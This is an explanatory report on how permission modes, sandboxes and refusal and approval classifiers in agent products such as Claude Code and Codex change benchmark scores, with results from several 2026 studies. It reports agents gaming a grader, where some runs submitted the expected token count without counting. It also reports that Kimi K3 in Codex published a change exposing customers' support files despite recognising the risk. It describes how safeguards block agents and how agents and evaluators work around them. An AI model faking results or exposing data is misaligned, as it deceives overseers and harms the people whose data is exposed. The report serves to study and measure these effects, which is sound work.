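# How Permission Layers and Built-in Safeguards in Agent Products Affect Capability Scores

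## What a capability score measures when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act on a computer, such as by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Companies sell agents as finished products, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer can give either one a bug report, and it will read the code, change it and run the tests. These products have built-in safeguards that ask the user to approve risky steps, confine the agent to part of the machine, withhold some tools, and scan requests for dangerous content.

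Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check at the end of each. The capability score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent passes. Leaderboards tend to list it beside the model's name, but a model cannot run commands on its own. The score therefore also depends on the software around the model, which may have blocked some of what the model tried to do.

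A harness is the software that passes tasks to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A scaffold here means a harness that an evaluator builds for testing, and a product harness is one that a vendor ships, such as Claude Code or Codex. A safeguard layer is any part of the system that can stop, alter or reroute the model's actions. A model-harness bundle is one model in one harness with fixed settings.

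Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, treat the model and harness together as the thing being tested. One of their results shows that the same model can score very differently in different product harnesses. On the same 89 command-line tasks, with no security restrictions in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 71.9% of trials in OpenAI's own Codex and 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build.

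### One task from prompt to score

In one of the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, the agent must compile the database program SQLite and put it on the PATH, the list of folders where the computer looks for programs.

The harness first gives the model a text containing the task, standing instructions, a list of tools and, after the first step, a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a proposal, such as a command that installs a compiler with administrator rights, but nothing happens on the computer until the harness executes an action. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as H[M], a harness H around a model M, and distinguishes the model's proposal y_t at each step t from the action a_t that the harness executes. One call to the model can lead to several actions or none. Of the six functions the paper assigns to a harness,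 one, "Govern", covers enforcing permissions and budgets.

In a product harness, the permission mode determines whether the compiler command runs immediately, waits for human approval, or is denied. An evaluator's scaffold usually runs it immediately.

The command then reaches the environment, meaning the machine with its files and network connection. Davidovich and colleagues tested agents under a strict policy, modelled on company security rules, that makes the system folders read-only, limits the network to a fixed list of sites and removes administrator rights. The operating system enforces the policy, so it applies equally to every harness. The agent gets the same errors as any other program, without an explanation. A write to a protected folder fails with a read-only error, and a request to a blocked site returns a bare HTTP 403.

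The harness adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next step. For most commercial models, each step is a new request to the provider's servers, where a refusal classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs, can end the exchange. A block can therefore come at the start or after an hour of work. Compiling SQLite is unlikely to trigger the classifier, but security-themed tasks in the same benchmark did, and OpenAI's servers cut some runs short with a message that the content was "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk".

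Finally, the score depends on the grader. Terminal-Bench's grader checks only the state of the machine, so even a run that hits its time limit can pass. On the SQLite task, 35 of 36 runs passed without restrictions, and none passed under the strict policy. Davidovich and colleagues then found working builds in the agents' workspace, a folder that the policy had left writable but the original check never searched. With a corrected check, 29 of the 36 runs under the strict policy passed. The score of zero was due to a read-only folder and a narrow grader, and had very little to do with whether the models could compile SQLite.

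### Which layers an evaluator's scaffold removes

The safeguard layers sit in different places, and an evaluator who swaps the product harness for a scaffold replaces only one of those places.

| Layer | Where it sits | In an evaluator's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts and permission mode | Product harness | Gone, unless the evaluator adds approval rules |
| Tool restrictions | Product harness | Gone; the evaluator's tool list takes their place |
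| Sandbox (limits on network, files and privileges) | Product harness, environment or both | The evaluator's own sandbox takes its place, looser or tighter |
| Refusal classifiers | Provider's servers | Still there |
| Fallback model (answers what the classifier blocked) | Provider's servers or the calling program | Runs only if the evaluator switches it on |
| Refusals trained into the model | Model weights | Still there |

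The last row covers refusals by the model itself, not a layer around it. It belongs in the table because these refusals lower a score in the same way, and no choice of harness removes them.

The upper rows are up to the evaluator. Inspect, the open-source testing framework published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has its own sandboxing system and can also run Claude Code or Codex unmodified. It supports approval policies too, so evaluators who use it can choose whether to test with approval prompts.

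Evaluators have much less control over classifiers. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on office work in 13,500 runs, all in the same plain Inspect loop with no product harness, and vendors' filters still ended ten runs. Four of those were runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5, three of Gemini 4, two of Claude Opus 5.5 and one of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In nine of the ten, the filter blocked the first request, before the agent had used any tool. The overall rate is very low, but eight of the ten blocks occurred on a single task about leaking secrets, so it is a poor guide to how often filters would end runs in a benchmark full of security tasks. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can also trigger the classifiers.

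Evaluators can avoid a classifier, but most ways of doing so depend on the provider. OpenAI, for example, gives organisations that enrol in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme more permissive access to the same model. Davidovich and colleagues had not enrolled, so their scores reflect the default access. Evaluators can avoid relying on the provider entirely only by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

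A classifier's block and a model's own refusal also look different in the logs. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal carries a machine-readable stop reason, while a model's refusal is ordinary text. A script can therefore count classifier refusals, but a person or another model has to read the agent's output to identify the model's own refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of biosecurity work, uses a judge model to read each run in full for some of its tasks, because refusals differed between providers and even between runs of the same task.

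### When a layer is a confound

A company that plans to run agents under the strict policy above has good reason to want scores from that policy, because its staff will have to work with the read-only folders. The same score is badly misleading for someone who wants to know whether current models can compile software. The company needs to know product capability, which is what a bundle achieves for a user with the safeguards as shipped. The other reader needs to know model capability, which is what the model can do when it has decent tools and no safeguard stops it.

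A confound is a factor other than the one under study that affects the score and differs between the things compared. An approval prompt that nobody answers is therefore a confound if the aim is to learn which model codes better and only one of the models had to face it. If the aim is to learn which product gets more done unattended, the prompt's effect is part of what the test should measure. A single question can also require removing some layers and keeping others. For example, a test might ask whether a stranger who buys ordinary access to a model could use it for hacking. The stranger can write a scaffold without approval prompts but cannot remove classifiers that run on the provider's servers, so a sensible test drops the prompts and keeps the classifiers. Anthropic sells one set of weights in two configurations, with and without extra safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)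 for the pair chooses the configuration for each test according to what the test is meant to show.

Putting every model in the same harness solves part of the problem. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in scores across many pairings of model and harness into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and an interaction between the two. The interaction exists because the same change of harness helps some models more than others. A fixed harness removes the harness part from a comparison but not the interaction, so the resulting ranking of models holds for that harness and may change in another.

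Zhang, Xu and colleagues also point out that people read the same score in three ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of progress on the benchmark, and as a description of the agent somebody might deploy. They accept only the last as well defined. That seems right, but model capability is still a meaningful notion, and claims about it need extra evidence on what the harness contributed.

That contribution can be large, and much of it has nothing to do with safeguards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Claude Code's other features more than offset any points lost to its permission layers, so the 9.5-point gap is not an estimate of the safeguards' effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines how harnesses help models and grades them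 by how many of the critical steps they take over. Strong and weak models tie when the harness takes over all of these steps. A harness can therefore make a model look better than it is by doing its work, or worse by blocking it, and a single percentage may combine both effects.

### What a failed run leaves open

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions, better tools or more attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Evaluators therefore tend to treat a measured score as a lower bound on a model's capability. The research organisation METR does this with its time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete.

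Safeguards that remove a tool or deny a command loosen the bound, as poor elicitation does. Starace's own experiment gives an idea of how large such effects can be and how easily the estimates change. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and found that the choice of scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software defect. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two, so the 28-point gap does not come purely from how the scaffolds organise the work.

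A pass is usually good evidence that the model can do the task. But one Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens (word fragments) in an online dataset, and Davidovich and colleagues found 13 passing runs in which the agent had simply submitted the expected number. In one of them, the policy had blocked the dataset and the agent had never counted anything. A fallback model's pass can also be recorded under another model's name.

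Failures are much harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the skill or refused the task itself. A classifier may have blocked the request, the harness or the environment may have blocked a command, or the grader may have checked the wrong folder. All of these can produce the same score of zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, describes one such case. By default, an agent may stop when a classifier refuses a request, and the run is still scored, typically as a zero "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An optional setting makes such a run end in a visible error instead.

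The reverse mistake, counting technical failures as refusals, also happens. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of automated hacking, reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. The published version withdraws the figure because the provider's servers had been short of capacity and the analysis had counted the failed requests as refusals.

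*When Agents Fail* partly addresses this problem by recording separately whether a run ended normally with something the grader could evaluate and whether the agent solved the task. This method detects crashes but does not reliably detect safeguards, because a classifier's refusal can arrive as an ordinary, successful response. The agent then stops and leaves files that the grader can evaluate, so the result looks like an ordinary failure to solve the task.

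Better logs help, but a logged block does not prove that it caused the failure. Under the strict policy, a third of the trials for which Davidovich and colleagues had complete records contained at least one denied operation, and some of those trials passed because the agent found another way. Determining the cause requires comparing them with several runs of the same task without the layer, since results vary from run to run. On the SQLite task, that comparison revealed the effects of the policy and the grader. On another task, which involves building the video game Doom for an unusual type of processor, all 36 runs failed under the strict policy, as did all 36 without it.

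## Approval prompts in runs with no human present

A developer at the keyboard can answer an approval prompt in a few seconds, but a benchmark run usually has nobody to answer it. What happens then depends mostly on the harness's permission mode.

### How Claude Code and Codex decide when to ask

Claude Code has six permission modes. Each sets a baseline, and users can add rules that allow, deny or always require approval for particular commands. The middle column below follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the last column gives the outcome in a non-interactive run, where Claude Code cannot show a prompt.

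| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest with nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in the settings) | Reads | Claude Code denies it |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and simple file commands in the working folder | Claude Code denies it |
| `plan` | Reads, and exploratory commands that a classifier approves | Edits stay blocked, because nobody approves the plan |
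| `auto` | Reads and edits in the working folder, and other actions that a classifier approves | The block stands and the run continues |
| `dontAsk` | Reads and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Claude Code denies the few calls that still need approval |

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a Python project. In Manual mode, the agent can read the code but needs approval to edit a file or run the tests. In `acceptEdits`, it can edit the file but still needs approval to run the tests. In `auto`, the edit happens immediately and the test command goes to a classifier. In `bypassPermissions`, both the edit and the tests run immediately.

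Codex splits the decision between two settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode limits what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. The usual combination for a project under version control is `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Codex can then read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The same bug fix would therefore probably trigger no prompts, unless the tests had to download something.

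An approval policy of `never` turns off the prompts but leaves the sandbox in place. If the sandbox blocks a download, a user could approve it under `on-request`, but under `never` the download fails because no one is asked. An evaluator who chooses `never` to avoid prompts can easily overlook that it also removes the only way around the restriction. Removing both the prompts and the sandbox requires a separate flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which OpenAI does not recommend for ordinary use.

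### Denied, stalled or stopped

Evaluators typically start Claude Code with the command `claude -p`, which runs it without an interactive screen. From version 2.1.302, such a run starts in Manual mode unless the evaluator chooses another mode, and Anthropic says Claude Code denies any call that needs approval. Evaluators can avoid these denials by adding allow rules, supplying a program that answers the requests, or switching modes. Earlier versions could start in auto mode if Claude Code did not fetch its remote settings, for example because the evaluator had turned off telemetry, so two evaluators could run the same command and test different safeguards.

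A run left in Manual mode with no allow rules can read a repository but cannot change it, so it will fail almost any coding task regardless of the model. That mistake is easy to notice because the score will be close to zero. A run in `acceptEdits` is more likely to mislead. The agent can write a patch but cannot run the tests on it, and some patches will be right the first time. The score would be low but believable, and readers could not tell from the percentage that the permission mode had lowered it.

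When a script drives the ordinary terminal interface, an unanswered prompt in Manual mode stalls the run until the benchmark's time limit. Anthropic has added a time limit for one kind of prompt, which appears in `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes when a command would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues. On a task with a 15-minute limit, one such wait takes up 13% of the time. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately. Prompts from the user's own "always ask" rules have no time limit.

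Some runs end early instead, mainly in modes where a model takes over the job of approving.

### When a classifier approves in place of the user

Both vendors introduced these modes partly because people stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval classifier checks whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for, unlike the refusal classifiers described earlier.

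In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which by default is Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier gets the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic strips the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the decision directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives only the name of the rule it broke.

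The default rules block several actions that are risky on a developer's laptop but ordinary in a disposable test container. These actions include running a script straight from the internet, force-pushing to a code repository, discarding uncommitted changes with `git reset --hard`, and deleting temporary files by wildcard. The rules allow an agent to install packages that the project already declares.

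A user can clear some of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation. The message has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite. In an unattended benchmark run, the task description is normally the only message from the user. Its wording, which the benchmark's author probably chose long before auto mode existed, may therefore affect whether the classifier lets the agent finish. The instruction "Remove the password from the repository's history" gives much weaker permission than one that names the force push and the branch.

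Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Switching from Manual to auto therefore changes the model's instructions as well as its permissions, and either change could cause a difference in score.

In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent can review requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. It reviews only those requests, and anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in this mode stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets.

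Codex and Claude Code handle repeated denials differently. Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code has similar thresholds, three in a row or 20 in total, but in an interactive session it only goes back to asking the user for approval when it reaches one. In a `claude -p` run with no way to prompt a user, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. The same number of denials could end a Codex run early but let a Claude Code run use the rest of its budget on an approach that will never work.

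Technical faults can also cause denials. Claude Code often has Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the model's own requests, and it denies any action for which no verdict arrives. After ten responses in a row with no verdict, it can stop the turn. According to Anthropic, verdicts can go missing when a proxy cuts responses short or rewrites the review results. Evaluators often put a proxy between the harness and the model to record what happens, and that proxy could cause denials unrelated to the task.

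### How a small denial rate adds up

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a classifier blocks, is more useful here than either vendor's approval figure. The 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject and the roughly 1% of requests that Codex's reviewer rejects include actions that deserved rejection. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on real traffic from people using the product. The rate could easily be higher on a benchmark full of unusual system administration.

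Even a low rate of wrongful denials matters in a long run. If each action is wrongly denied with probability q, independently of the others, a run of n actions has no wrongful denials with probability (1 − q)^n. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a 40-action run has a 0.99^40, or about 67%, chance of avoiding one. At 0.4%, the chance is about 85%. For a 200-action run, the chances fall to 13% and 45%, so this kind of gate most affects the long tasks that evaluators use to test the strongest models.

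The loss in score should be smaller than this, because a denied action does not have to mean a failed task. If the classifier blocks an installation script from the internet, the agent may be able to get the same tool from a package manager. Let r be the share of wrongful denials after which the agent finds another permitted route. A run then gets through without a fatal denial with probability (1 − q(1 − r))^n. For 40 actions, this gives:

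| Wrongful denials per action | Agent never recovers | Recovers half the time | Recovers 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 0.4% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

A model that would pass 70% of tasks with no gate would score about 47% in the worst of these cases. At the same denial rate, it would score about 65% if it recovered four times out of five. These scores are illustrative because neither company gives a value for r. Trębacz and colleagues say only that Codex "often recovers on its own" after a rejection.

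Recovery also depends on what the agent is told after a denial. After an ordinary error, the agent is free to try something else. When Auto-review rejects an action, OpenAI's Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. This is sensible when the rejection was right, but if it was wrong and nobody is there to ask, an agent that follows the instruction will give up on a task it could have finished.

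Two of the table's assumptions probably make it too pessimistic for auto mode. Reads and most edits never reach the classifier, so if the error rate applies only to reviewed actions, n should count only those. If 10 of a run's 40 actions are reviewed, the chance of no denial at the 1% rate rises from 67% to 90%.

Denials are also unlikely to be independent. The classifier works from fixed rules, and Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean it lacks context about the user's systems. Suppose the average rate is still 1%, but all the wrongful denials fall on one task in twenty, where the classifier blocks a fifth of the actions. Then only 5% of tasks are affected, though nearly every run of those tasks includes a wrongful denial. The average score falls much less than the formula suggests, but rerunning the affected tasks will not help, because the same rule will block the same command.

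### Which settings published tests use

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) describes its permission settings in unusual detail. The benchmark tests whether coding agents cause harm during programming work. It covers 11 models in five harnesses, and all the runs took place inside containers. Claude Code ran with permission checks disabled, and Codex ran with both its approvals and its built-in sandbox disabled. OpenCode approved permitted tools automatically. Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no permission layer.

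Feng and colleagues list these permissive settings as a limitation and warn against reading the results as performance under the products' stricter modes. The warning applies to the scores for both capability and harm. Each risky task has a harmless twin, used to test whether the agent can do the underlying work. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins in all four attempts. It caused verified harm at least once in 20.9% of the risky tasks whose twins it had completed.

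Turning the permission checks back on could lower both figures, and the harm figure might well fall more. The benchmark's risk categories come partly from auto mode's own safety policy, so many of its tasks create opportunities for the kind of action the classifier is meant to block. The 20.9% is useful evidence of how the model behaves when nothing stops it, but a poor estimate of how often a Claude Code user in auto mode would come to harm.

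Other published comparisons don't state the permission mode. METR ran Claude Code and Codex on its own tasks using ready-made wrappers from inspect_swe, a package for the Inspect testing framework. Its write-up lists the changes it made to the wrappers, such as retrying requests that had timed out, but not the permission mode. METR's scores suggest that the agents could at least edit files and run commands, though a classifier could still have blocked an occasional step.

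None of this work isolates the effect of approval prompts on a score. Feng and colleagues kept their permissive settings throughout, and METR changed the entire harness at once. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers who adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But those users may have already differed from their colleagues, and counting pull requests doesn't measure how many tasks were solved. A proper test would hold the model, harness version and tasks fixed, change only the permission mode, and repeat each task several times. A test of Claude Code would also have to account for auto mode's extra instruction to keep going.

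### What a human's answer adds

When a person is present, an approval prompt can raise a score as well as lower it, because the person's answer may contain information that the agent did not have. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, and a user who rejects the plan can say what to change. If the agent has misread the task, a one-sentence correction could turn a failure into a pass. In an unattended run with all permissions granted, no one can correct the misreading before the agent edits the code.

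How much information people give depends heavily on what they are asked. The blog Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, says that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax also describes a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. People blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Supervision therefore probably benefits a capability score mostly through reviewing plans and answering questions, and very little through clicking through individual commands.

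The lack of a user can also change how the model behaves. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help to a user who was not there. Feng and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Kimi K3, running in Codex, had a task that included making a company's internal support files downloadable without a login. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited the harness's "approval policy: never" and the instruction to work autonomously, and published the change. In another run with the same model, harness and instructions, it decided that the policy did not override its own judgement about safety, and stopped.

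A person could have settled the matter in a few words. To include that kind of help in a benchmark, an evaluator would need a person or script to answer questions about the task the same way in every run. A script that only approved every command would match users' decisions 97% of the time, but it would give the agent no information, so the score should be about the same as with the prompts switched off.

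## Sandboxes and limits on network, files and privileges

A sandbox can restrict a command's access even when the permission mode lets the command start. For example, a Python package installer might start immediately but then fail to download the package or write to a system folder.

### What the agent sees when a sandbox blocks it

Davidovich and colleagues built the strict policy described earlier from ordinary Linux features, and each of its limits produces its own kind of error.

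| Limit | What the strict policy allows | What the agent sees when it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 205 domains, including GitHub and the main Python package index, through a proxy | HTTP 403 from the proxy, or a refused connection if a command tries to go around it |
| Files | Writing to the workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders; the rest of the system is read-only | A read-only file system error (EROFS) |
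| Privileges | An ordinary user account with no route to administrator rights, known on Linux as root | A permission error (EPERM), or a failed `sudo` command |

The limits also apply to every program the agent starts, so the agent cannot get around them by putting a blocked command in a script. Before each run, automated checks confirmed that every limit worked and that permitted operations still succeeded. If a required check failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again on a fresh machine.

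Websites themselves can also return a 403 error, so it is reasonable for an agent to try again or look for a mirror site. Trials that hit a network block recorded an average of 10.5 network denials, with a maximum of 171. Trials with a blocked file write each recorded exactly one file-write denial. The researchers estimate that 62% of the network denials came from repeat attempts to reach a site already blocked in the same trial. Package installers retry automatically, so the model will have chosen only some of those repeats.

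Commercial products often tell the agent more about what was blocked. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox names the blocked site in the command's result, and the agent may then try to rerun the command outside the sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how agents in the coding tool Cursor kept retrying the same blocked command. The company then changed the output to name the restriction and, in some cases, suggest asking for more permissions. Scores on its internal benchmark improved "significantly", though Haugland gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because an agent that knows the network is off has no reason to try one download mirror after another.

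### How far scores fall under company-style policies

In August 2026, Davidovich and colleagues released Boundary-Bench, software that adds these limits to an existing benchmark. They tested 12 model-harness bundles on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three policies, with three trials per task, or 9,612 trials in total. The open policy gives the agent root, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system. The no-root policy removes root but leaves the network and files open. The strict policy applies all the limits in the table above, which the researchers mapped to a US government catalogue of security controls.

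OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four models in a scaffold called Terminus-2. Every bundle passed fewer trials and cost more under the strict policy. The fifth column below leaves out seven tasks that the policy made impossible.

| Model | Open policy | Strict policy | Change, all 89 tasks | Change, 82 solvable tasks | Change in cost |
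|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 points | −2.4 points | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 | −3.2 | +29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | −11.2 | −4.0 | +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 | −4.1 | +33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | −12.3 | −6.1 | +35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | −15.4 | −10.9 | +36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | −15.7 | −9.7 | +23% |
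| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | −16.5 | −11.8 | +34% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | −12.2 | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | −17.6 | −13.0 | +31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | −12.2 | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 | −13.5 | +21% |

Scores from an open environment can therefore be a poor guide to how models compare in a restricted one. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, run in the same version of Claude Code, were 1.5 points apart under the open policy and 8.2 points apart under the strict policy. Grok 4.5 best maintained its success rate, but its cost rose far more than any other model's.

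The researchers give no confidence intervals for these losses and describe them as a spread, not a ranking. The variation between the three repetitions suggests a standard error of a little over two points on the difference between two bundles' losses. Sonnet 5 therefore almost certainly lost more than Grok 4.5, but the 2.6 points between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found similar variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, where a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

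Most of the loss appeared when the agents lost root access. The average success rate across the 12 bundles fell from about 74% to 61% without root, and then to 59% under the strict policy. Four bundles scored slightly higher under the strict policy than under the no-root policy, most likely by chance.

The network and file limits might look more harmful if they had been applied first. The benchmark includes a reference solution for each task, and the strict policy breaks 32 of these solutions on tasks that are still solvable. For 11 of the 32, the network limits and the limits on files and privileges each break the solution, so many of these had probably stopped working before the network limits were added. Measuring the effect of the network limits alone would require restricting the network while leaving the agent with root.

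### Impossible tasks, faulty checks and harder work

About half of the fall from 74% to 59% has causes other than the agents becoming worse at the work.

Under the strict policy, seven of the 89 tasks became impossible for any model to complete honestly. Six explicitly require the agent to change something in a read-only location, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh, the task about counting tokens in an online dataset, needs a file from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and is not among the 205 allowed domains.

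Davidovich and colleagues showed that each of the other 82 tasks has at least one solution. The benchmark's own reference solutions still worked on 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the other 32. Some of the new solutions would be hard to find. For example, one task requires the agent to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator, and the researchers' solution takes the emulator from an archive of old Ubuntu releases. The existence of a solution doesn't show that an agent could reasonably find it within the time limit.

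Faulty checks caused a smaller part of the drop. Five graders required a detail that the task had not, and the researchers broadened them to accept equivalent solutions. Only two of these repairs changed the strict-policy results, one on the SQLite task described earlier and the other on a statistical sampling task, where seven trials changed from fail to pass.

The line between a faulty check and a real failure is not always clear. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model with a package called RStan. The agents calculated the right values in 34 of the 36 trials under the strict policy, but all 36 failed because each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it, and the grader opened a fresh session. The researchers count these as real failures. Someone who only needed the numbers might count them as successes, which would reduce the average loss on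 the solvable tasks by about one point.

The rest of the drop came from tasks that were still possible but became harder. On the 82 solvable tasks, with the repaired graders, success fell from 72.5% under the open policy to 66.9% without root and 65.1% under the strict policy. Losing root accounts for 5.6 points of that 7.4-point drop.

Based on the published figures, the 14-point average drop consists of roughly 6 points from impossible tasks, 1 from faulty checks and 7 from harder work. The impossible tasks lowered every bundle's score by a similar amount, so they make the policy look more damaging but don't help much in identifying which model works best under it. On the solvable tasks alone, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 13.5.

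### How the extra failures happen

Agents rarely gave up when a restriction blocked them. The following table covers the 82 solvable tasks.

| Outcome | Open | No root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues counted a failed run as out of time if it used at least 95% of the task's time limit, and as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task. They left out the 0.4% of runs that ended in technical errors. Of the additional failures under the strict policy, roughly 59% ran out of time and 37% ended with a wrong solution.

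Models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts. When models in Codex failed, they almost always finished in time but produced something that did not work. A longer time limit might therefore help the Terminus-2 bundles but do very little for the Codex ones.

The extra failures were also concentrated on the 32 tasks where the policy breaks the reference solution. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still works, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. The two groups were about equally hard under the open policy, so task difficulty is unlikely to explain why one group's success rate fell more.

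Before paying for any model runs, an evaluator can run a benchmark's reference solutions inside the proposed sandbox. If a reference solution fails there, the sandbox is likely to lower scores on that task. This check won't identify every affected run, because an agent may choose an approach that the sandbox blocks even when the reference solution works.

Costs also rose more on the 32 affected tasks. Under the strict policy, their average cost was 2.59 times the open-policy figure, compared with 1.14 times on the other 50. Even successful runs on the affected tasks took 36% longer and used 70% more tokens.

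To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. One task was to compile CompCert, a compiler for the C language. Under the strict policy, the success rate stayed close to 84%, but the median cost rose to 2.9 times its previous level. The other task was to train an image classifier with Caffe, an old software library. Its success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and the median cost tripled.

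They then read all 200 runs under the strict policy. The added cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building tools from source because the agent could not install a ready-made version. The CompCert result would make the strict policy look harmless on a leaderboard that showed only success rates. If the evaluator had capped spending at twice the normal cost, many of these runs would probably have failed.

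### Whether the model or the harness copes better

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points, but it ran in a different harness from every other model, so Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in each other's harness.

| Model and harness | Open | Strict | Change | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 points | +167% |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | −13.9 | +98% |
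| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | −9.0 | −20% |

Grok 4.5 lost almost twice as many points in Codex as in Grok Build, so its strong result in the main comparison is partly due to the harness. For Luna, by contrast, the strict policy removed about the same share of passes in both harnesses, roughly a quarter of the trials it would otherwise have passed. Luna lost half as many points in Grok Build because it had far fewer passes to lose there.

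This experiment covered only two models, so it cannot isolate the harness's effect on the results of the other ten. Changing the harness also changes the model's instructions and tools.

Provider-side safeguards also ran throughout the tests. They intervened in 98 trials across five of the 12 bundles and ended 73 of those trials. They affected 28 trials under the open policy, 41 without root and 29 under the strict policy, so the number did not rise steadily as the policies became stricter. Under the open policy, failures caused by these interventions lowered no bundle's score by more than 2.2 points.

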